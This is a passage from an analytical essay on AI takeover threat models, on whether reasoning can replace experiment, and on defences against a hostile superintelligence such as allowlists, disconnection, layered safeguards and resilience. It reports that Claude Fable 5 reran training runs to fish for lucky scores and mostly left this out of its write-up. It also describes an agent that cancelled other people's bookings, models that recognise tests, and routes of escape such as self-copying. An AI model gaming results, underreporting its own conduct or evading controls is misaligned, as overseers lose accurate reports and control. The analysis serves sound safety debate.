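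Kokotajlo and titotal were both about 95 per cent sure or more that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria could exist, if any material would do. Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that a diamond one was possible in principle, though he expected other materials to be easier, while titotal gave it no more than 10 per cent. titotal also argued that an AI working in secret would have to either go at the pace of human technicians or wait years for people to build an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with a whole nation's help could build the laboratory in a year or two. titotal objected on grounds of power more than intelligence, replying that somebody in that nation would surely give the plan away.

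Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 per cent and suspected that titotal's figures were made up too. Estimating such figures one technology at a time, as Epoch AI proposes, would give them a better basis for argument.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam and the apple is the most extreme version of the idea that reasoning can replace experiment. In another essay, titotal tried to refute it, starting with Newton's theory of gravity, which is simpler than the theory of Einstein's that replaced it.

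Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

6.7 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5^2 ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons.

If their gravitational pull on each other were the only force acting on the two apples for ten seconds, each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. (An arithmetic error makes titotal's figure about ten times smaller, but no webcam could detect either movement.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does. The video would show the apples falling side by side rather than towards each other, which looks more like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity than for it.

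In an essay, titotal asked readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass. Many explanations would fit the pictures. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. titotal then revealed that both pictures were computer graphics, made by programs that contained no theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he said only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one. The ideal reasoner he had in mind weighs every possible theory and favours those that take less information to state, and general relativity can be stated briefly. A real video would also contain shadows, colours and a background, which reveal more than the fall itself.

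On this reading the claim may well be true, but it has very little content, because a reasoner that weighs every possible theory was already considering relativity before the first frame. Suppose that each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, and that relativity takes 100 bits more than Newton's theory (an invented figure). Relativity then starts out about 10^30 times less likely, and three frames of a falling apple cannot change that because both theories predict the same fall. No real computer could weigh every possible theory anyway, since there are infinitely many.

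Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed box, such as a spaceship, could not tell gravity from steady acceleration. Apples of different masses falling at the same rate are a clue to this. The video therefore contains a hint of relativity, but not the measurements that would show whether the hint is worth following.

titotal agrees that no real AI would have so little to go on. One that has read the physics literature knows about relativity from the start. What matters for unfamiliar technology is whether existing records contain clues to effects that nobody has described yet, as they contained Mercury's orbit in 1915. They probably contain some, but nobody can say how many until somebody finds them.

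### Limits that thought cannot remove

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by about twenty days, since the errors grow a thousandfold in ten doublings. Another twenty days would require another thousandfold improvement. Better reasoning cannot replace measurements that nobody made. But an AI could avoid plans that need such forecasts, or correct its course as it goes.

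Missing data is a more serious obstacle, because a mind can't deduce a fact that all its evidence leaves open. The strength of gravity can't be derived from Newton's law, so in 1798 Henry Cavendish used a delicate balance to measure the pull of two lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms each. Nobody could have found the answer by watching apples fall. Similarly, predicting which cells of a memory chip will flip in a Rowhammer attack requires data about that particular chip, because the answer depends on its tiny irregularities.

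A simulation can replace an experiment only if a computer can carry out the calculation. Quantum mechanics describes molecules extremely well, but an exact description of *n* particles, even if each has only two possible states, can require 2^*n* numbers. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and according to titotal, good ones can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

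A superintelligence might find better approximations, use quantum computers for some problems, or choose molecules that are easy to simulate. It would only need to solve enough problems for one plan. But people usually learn how far to trust an approximation by checking it against an experiment, and an AI that worked with unfamiliar materials would have few experimental results to check against.

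### Can today's AIs invent?

Tests of how well AIs do research can show whether they learn more from an experiment as they improve, although the AIs of 2026 are not superintelligent. Most of these tests concern AI research itself, where an experiment is a program and the results arrive within hours.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

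Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better but still could not match it. The models used their experiments badly even though the experiments were quick, so slow laboratories do not explain these results.

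Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* found much more skill at a narrower task. The company asked 18 models to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, and so closed

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82 per cent

of the gap without access to the internet. No model found a fundamentally new method.

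Nearly all the models had the same good ideas, and the best models differed from the rest mainly in how they experimented. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly wrong figure for how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the model measured the variation itself. In 42, it also found that the difference between two recipes varies less when both are tested from the same random starting point, which let it detect smaller differences with the same compute. Several models built small simulations to avoid a full training run. These are some of the substitutes for experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and the stronger models were better at using them.

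The two tests probably had different results because Prime Intellect's models could improve a score a little at a time, whereas Epoch AI's needed a new idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar success, in which an AI system made a piece of code for graphics processors run over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Experts judged its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a study published in July, AI agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

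Such findings go out of date quickly. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign that models learned from repeatedly playing a complicated game. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI was recording scores above the median human's. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

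### Rediscovering physics

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a more direct test of whether reasoning can replace experiment, by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests a general version, in which a committee secretly picks a past breakthrough and gives the AI everything known before it. Success would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since the AI could not order any new experiments.

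*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) recounts early attempts to have models rediscover later science from old texts, most of which failed. One researcher trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it the results of an experiment that led Einstein to the idea of light particles. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it usually only imitated the language of old books. It had 3.3 billion parameters, according to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, which is tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models. Another team's model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because misdated texts had slipped into its training data.

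Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave an AI the orbits of many imaginary planets that all obeyed Newton's laws. The AI learned something from them but produced a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and every one was wrong. More data of the same kind did not lead it to the simple rule behind all the orbits.

AIs do better when they can choose their own experiments. The British research agency ARIA built a system called Albert and put it in five simulated worlds with made-up laws in fields such as chemistry, physics and genetics, which it had to discover by trial and error. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that the leading models had improved sharply in six months, though much more in some worlds than in others. This gives some support to the expectation that AIs will become good experimenters, but Albert still needed experiments,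 which take no time to set up in a simulation.

Some research groups have now connected AIs to laboratories. The AI plans an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to plan the next one. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) also reports that AIs are better at physics than their test scores suggested. When researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers that had been marked wrong, they found real physics mistakes in only 12.

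Automated laboratories weaken titotal's dilemma, because an AI with access to one does not have to wait for human technicians. They also make it easier for people to keep a record of every experiment. Robots can work through the night and prepare samples faster, but they can't shorten a reaction that takes six hours. To find out how much experimental time and work is unavoidable, researchers could give the same problem and the same robots to a series of increasingly capable AIs, and count the days and rounds of experiment each one needed.

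## Why guarding one route is a weak defence, and what might be better

Anyone protecting against a hostile AI has to choose defences before knowing which route it would take. Counterterrorism officials have the same problem with human attackers, and the security expert Bruce Schneier has argued for twenty years that these officials often handle it badly.

### Movie-plot threats

In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) complained that officials were defending against particular stories instead of against terrorism. The hijackers of September 2001 used small blades, so airports banned small pointed objects. Richard Reid hid a bomb in his shoes, so passengers had to take theirs off. After the London bombings of July 2005, New York's police started searching bags on the subway. Schneier defines a movie-plot threat as one that would make a great film but is much too specific to build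 a security policy around. He has held contests for the best new one, and the rules of the eighth specified "nothing too science fictional".

A defence against a movie plot works only if the defenders guess the plot correctly. If they spend billions protecting subways and terrorists bomb a less protected bus instead, the subways are safer but the money is wasted. Some of these measures also do harm. Officials switched off mobile phone service in tunnels around New York in case a bomber used a phone as a trigger. Schneier pointed out that a bomber could use some other trigger, and that phones had saved lives on 11 September because communications help defenders far more than attackers.

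One of his readers replied that copycats often follow a famous attack, which is a fair reason to keep the extra checks for a while, though not for years. Officials also have a selfish reason to keep them. If the next attack hits a chemical plant, the public will ask why nobody protected chemical plants, and won't accept "we didn't know the target".

Schneier would spend the money on investigation, which can stop attackers whatever they are planning, and on emergency response, which limits the damage whatever they have done. He thinks defences work best at the start of an attack, when people are planning, recruiting and raising money, and in the aftermath, because nobody has to guess the plot at either stage. His example is the group in London that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Ordinary police work caught them, and it would also have caught them if they had chosen trains.

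In the comments under *Movie-Plot Threats*, a blog post about the 2005 essay, a reader complained that officials kept excusing themselves by saying they didn't know what was coming. Schneier replied that he wanted "security that works even if they didn't know", because officials won't know in advance.

A government that prepared only for the ending of *AI 2027* would repeat the mistake with the shoes. Such scenarios may still be of some use to defenders. The US Department of Homeland Security once hired science-fiction writers to think of ways terrorists could attack America, and Schneier called the exercise embarrassing. In *Imagining Threats* (2009), he worried that if the writers came up with 137 risks, people would raise their own estimate of how many risks there were, even if they thought 137 absurd. But he conceded that such brainstorming can lead to new insights, and objected only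 to relying on it too much.

### Hail and burglars

Schneier's 2005 essay originally had a paragraph about Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans a few days earlier. A reader objected that the comparison was misleading because terrorists, unlike the weather, can switch to another form of attack. The reader argued that if New Orleans stays where it is, a storm of that strength will eventually hit it again, so the city should prepare for exactly that. Schneier agreed, said he had added the paragraph at the last second, and asked for it to be removed.

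Suppose a house has ten windows, all equally easy to break, and the owner can afford shutters for five. Hail falls on all the windows alike, so the shutters prevent about half the damage. A burglar needs only one window and can see which five have no shutters, so the shutters do almost nothing to keep him out. They might still persuade a lazy burglar to try next door, but that would not work on an AI that needs something in this particular house.

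Some natural hazards can adapt to defences. Schneier hesitated to list a fungus that was destroying wheat crops among his movie plots, because "there's no intelligence by the attacker". But a fungus can evolve to infect a variety of wheat that used to resist it. This happens by chance over many seasons, and plant breeders can often keep up. A superintelligence would search for gaps in a defence deliberately, and might find one before the defenders had finished building it.

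### When one block is worth having

The argument from many routes can be turned round to ask what a defence is worth. With twenty independent routes that each have a 5 per cent chance of working, the AI's chance of success is about 64 per cent. If defenders block one route completely, it becomes

1 − 0.95^19 ≈ 0.62, or 62 per cent.

A perfect defence against one route has lowered the danger by about two percentage points.

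Now suppose that one route has a 50 per cent chance and the other nineteen have 0.5 per cent each. The total is

1 − 0.5 × 0.995^19 ≈ 0.55, or 55 per cent,

which is a little less than before. But if defenders block the first route, the total falls to

1 − 0.995^19 ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

The same effort has now removed five sixths of the danger. (All these figures are invented.)

The contrast is sharper if the AI gets only one attempt and picks its best route. Blocking one of twenty equal routes then leaves its chance of success at 5 per cent, while blocking the 50 per cent route cuts its chance to 0.5 per cent.

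So specific defences are worthwhile when most of the risk is in a few places. Schneier says much the same about targets. If terrorists have seven possible targets, defending five greatly reduces the damage they can do, but if they have a million, they won't notice that five are defended. When somebody proposed guarding a football stadium in Pennsylvania day and night, he estimated that the United States had about 200,000 places like it. Guarding them all with five police officers each would take a million officers and, at $100,000 an officer per year, cost $100 billion a year.

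Defenders have to know where the risk is. In the second case, people who had thought only of the 50 per cent route would block it and believe they were safe, but they would still face a 9 per cent chance of defeat. Yudkowsky expects unlisted routes to hold most of the danger from a superintelligence, and if he is right, the real position is worse than in this example. Someone who thinks an AI would mostly have to use known means can expect blocking the worst of them to help much more.

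Defenders can also look for a step that many routes share. If ten of the twenty equal routes require the AI to copy itself to an outside computer, preventing that step lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds from 64 to about 40 per cent. This works even if the defenders don't know what the AI would have done with the copy.

### Defences that need less guessing

Several kinds of defence cover attacks that nobody has listed, though each of them still assumes something.

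| Defence | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Permitting only listed actions | The listed actions are harmless, separately and together |
| Removing abilities and connections | Defenders know what the system can still do |
| Defence in depth | The layers do not all fail for the same reason |
| Resilience | Enough people and institutions survive the first blow to recover |

People usually restrict a system by banning whatever is known to be dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves*, wrote that nobody can list every restriction and that a creative AI will find the ones you forgot. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and did not think to exclude his food or his daughter. They also describe a real case in which an AI agent got somebody into a full gym class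 by cancelling other people's reservations, which presumably nobody had thought to forbid.

Raghavan and Schneier want companies to measure how far an AI's actions drift from what people meant. Their argument also supports giving an agent a list of permitted actions instead of a list of banned ones. An agent that may only read the timetable and book an empty place can't cancel anyone's reservation, even if its owner never imagined that it might. Forgetting to ban a harmful action leaves the agent free to take it, but an owner who forgets to permit a useful action will soon notice that the agent can't do it, and can add it to the list.

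Harmless actions may still combine into a harmful plan. An agent with 20 permitted actions can arrange them into 3.2 million (20^5) sequences of five, and nobody will check them all by hand. A permitted action can also have an effect the defenders don't know about. For example, almost any list of permitted actions would let a program read its own memory, which is enough to carry out a Rowhammer attack.

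Such lists also suit narrow jobs better than broad ones. Amodei writes that millions of people talk to Claude about so many subjects that nobody could write a complete set of safeguards in advance. Anthropic therefore tries to give Claude good values to apply in new situations, along with a few absolute prohibitions. This may be the only practical approach for a general assistant, but it is meant to keep an AI from becoming hostile and doesn't protect against one that already is.

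Removing an ability altogether takes less foresight than guarding individual routes of attack. Even a very clever attacker cannot break into a computer over a network if the computer has no network connection. The defenders then only have to be right about which abilities remain, though the memory that doubled as a radio transmitter shows that they may be wrong. Even in that case, removing the ordinary connections helped, because the transmitter was far too slow for a large AI to copy itself out.

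Companies and governments are mostly moving the other way. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026) warned that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. An AI is easy to disconnect until a power grid depends on it, after which the operators may have to choose between leaving a suspect system in charge and risking a blackout.

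### Layers with the same hole

Defence in depth means using several different safeguards so that the failure of one is not fatal. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, the proportion that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Suppose instead that half of each layer's failures come from a flaw that all three share. About 5 per cent of attacks now get through, fifty times as many. A fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly help, though it might make the defenders feel safer.

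Amodei wants to "obtain safety and reliability in several different, independent ways", for instance by training an AI to behave well and also inspecting its inner workings to see whether the training succeeded. He applies the same idea to stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but people can trick any model into ignoring its training, so Anthropic added a separate filter. The filter makes up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and Amodei fears that competition will tempt companies to save the money by going without one.

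Shared flaws are more dangerous when the attacker is intelligent, because it will look for them. Three guards who take orders from the same supervisor may seem like three layers of defence, but an attacker needs to deceive only the supervisor. Using one AI to watch another has the same weakness if both had similar training, which is why Amodei doubts that AIs would keep one another in check.

It is safer to combine defences that have little in common. A computer might run software with a machine-checked proof of security, have no network connection, and need two people's approval before it can do anything irreversible. A hardware fault could undermine the security that the proof guarantees, but it wouldn't make either person easier to deceive. Even so, nobody can calculate how safe this arrangement is, because the chance that a superintelligence would get past each layer is unknown.

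### Recovering from an attack

Emergency response depends less on guessing than the rest of Schneier's advice. During Katrina, power cuts shut down the main communications system of the New Orleans police, who had no backup and could not talk to one another. A backup would have been just as useful after a bombing, a cyberattack or an earthquake. Resilience, the broader ability to take damage, keep working and recover, includes spare equipment, stocks of essential goods, and ways to run important services by hand.

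Amodei expects less from this kind of defence against biological attacks, because a disease spreads by itself, while the response requires many people to organise detection, treatment and vaccination very quickly. He supports research into better defences, but expects prevention to remain the main defence until they improve.

*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future in 2026, makes the more basic objection that efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is true of anything that helps only after a catastrophe. But in several of the stories about AI victory, people spend a long time weakened but not yet beaten. If the world had recovered from the plague in Sable's story within months, Sable would have had less time to gain power, and people might have wondered where the plague came from.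 Resilience could therefore help prevent the final defeat, unless the AI won in a single blow.

### Three policies

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should not build superintelligence. Every route to defeat, including the ones nobody can describe, requires a superintelligence to exist, so a ban blocks them all without anyone having to guess the AI's plan. The essay from Imagining the Digital Future reaches the same conclusion and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. It says other measures may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level".

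The ban assumes that governments would know what to forbid and could stop anyone from breaking the rules in secret. Amodei calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable". In his view, the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't use it, others soon will, and authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argued in July 2026 that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he wrote that regulation would have to be global, which "feels like an impossible prospect in today's world". Both are arguing that a ban isn't achievable, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about who would win, that is no reason to expect defence to work instead.

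Amodei wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", starting with disclosure laws, and he thinks the time for specific rules on biological weapons may be near. He also wants democracies to deny advanced chips to authoritarian states, which would give the democracies a few years to build AI more carefully. He accepts that much stronger action may become necessary, but first wants better evidence of danger and "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules".

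That last condition conflicts with Yudkowsky's argument. If the decisive route can't be foreseen, the specific evidence may not appear until the attack. Amodei could fairly answer that people can learn whether AIs deceive their makers or resist control without knowing how a hostile one would attack. He describes tests in which AIs have already done such things. But he also reports that Claude can sometimes tell when it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that no defence is needed.

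Kapoor and colleagues want a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, with giving AIs the right goals as only one part. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping such models in a few trusted hands. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slower progress in AI as the main way to keep society safe. Their policy is the closest to Schneier's. It makes most sense if AI's effects spread as gradually as they expect, and would give much less protection if a superintelligence could do irreversible harm before institutions had adapted.

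A government could adopt parts of all three. Backup communications would be useful under a ban, and disclosure rules would help enforce it. The main disagreement is over whether to permit the next, more powerful system while the other defences are incomplete.

### An adversary who can get round anything

A defence may be worth having even if a perfect adversary would beat it. A real superintelligence would have finite ability, time and equipment, so a defence could help by delaying it for a month or forcing it to take a step that people might notice. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee a win in every contest, since an adult who knows tic-tac-toe can hold any opponent to a draw. Somebody can object to any defence above that a superintelligence would find a way round it, but that objection applies equally to a sealed computer and an open one, even though the sealed one gives an attacker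 far fewer options.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a related objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the scenario lets the AI grow far stronger while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the scenario also implies that cancer and even ageing would be curable by 2029, and a world with such advanced medicine should also have much better protection against disease. He admitted that many of his proposed countermeasures look unrealistic to deploy soon in the present world, but the scenario assumes a world with far more advanced technology.

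This is a strong objection to stories in which only the attacker makes progress. It is weaker against *AI 2027* than it first appears, because the hostile AI in that story invents the cures. If people get their defences from that AI, every layer shares a flaw. Buterin's point holds best if many people have strong tools that don't depend on the AI they are trying to resist.

Yudkowsky and Soares can admit that some defences are better than others and still say that none is good enough to bet everyone's life on. This is a better argument than saying that all defences are useless, but it depends on disputable estimates of how well the defences would work.

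### Worst-case thinking

Schneier has also criticised the habit of planning around the worst thing anyone can imagine. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He had four objections:

- It considers the risks of an action and neglects the benefits.
- It expects whoever proposes the action to prove that the nightmare is impossible.
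- It can support any policy or its opposite. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run out of electricity and collapse into anarchy.
- It rewards ignorance, because it concentrates on what people can imagine and not on what they know.

The third objection applies to AI. Building a superintelligence might kill everyone, and not building one might leave people without a cure for some future plague, so someone who looks only at worst cases has no way to choose. The philosopher Don Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, adds that if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even the slightest chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. Since any invention might have some unimagined catastrophic effect, this reasoning would forbid all inventions.

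Both criticisms are right about arguments that start from a mere possibility. They don't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that extinction is the likely result and give reasons. People can also take a smaller risk seriously without invoking infinities. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, a finite number that a government can weigh against the benefits of AI if it has some evidence for the 1 per cent.

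Schneier wrote in the same essay that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants to change things, who should have to show that the change would be an improvement. This rule could help the people he is criticising, because Yudkowsky and Soares could say that building a superintelligence is the change. AI companies might answer that steady technical progress is the status quo and that a worldwide ban would be the change, so the rule does not fully settle the dispute.

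Schneier himself does not think AI could cause human extinction, as he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* after signing the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He had signed to say that the risk was worth taking seriously "but not something to panic over", and he resolved to stop signing group statements. He also expected people to see new dangers coming long before they arrived, and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that merely annoying machines would appear well before belligerent ones. Two years later, he endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "sober" and praised it for covering "the very real risks of AI", without saying he accepted its conclusion.

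So both sides can use his principle. A sceptic can call the story of Sable a movie plot and refuse to base policy on it. A defender can agree, and add that stopping Sable's particular plan would leave all the others. Both would be applying it correctly, because it is about how to prepare for a threat, not how large the threat is. Schneier had separate evidence that the danger from terrorism was small. Attacks were rare, and even those of 11 September killed fewer people than car crashes kill in the United States in a month. No such figures exist for superintelligence, so an estimate of the danger has to come from evidence about what such a system could do.
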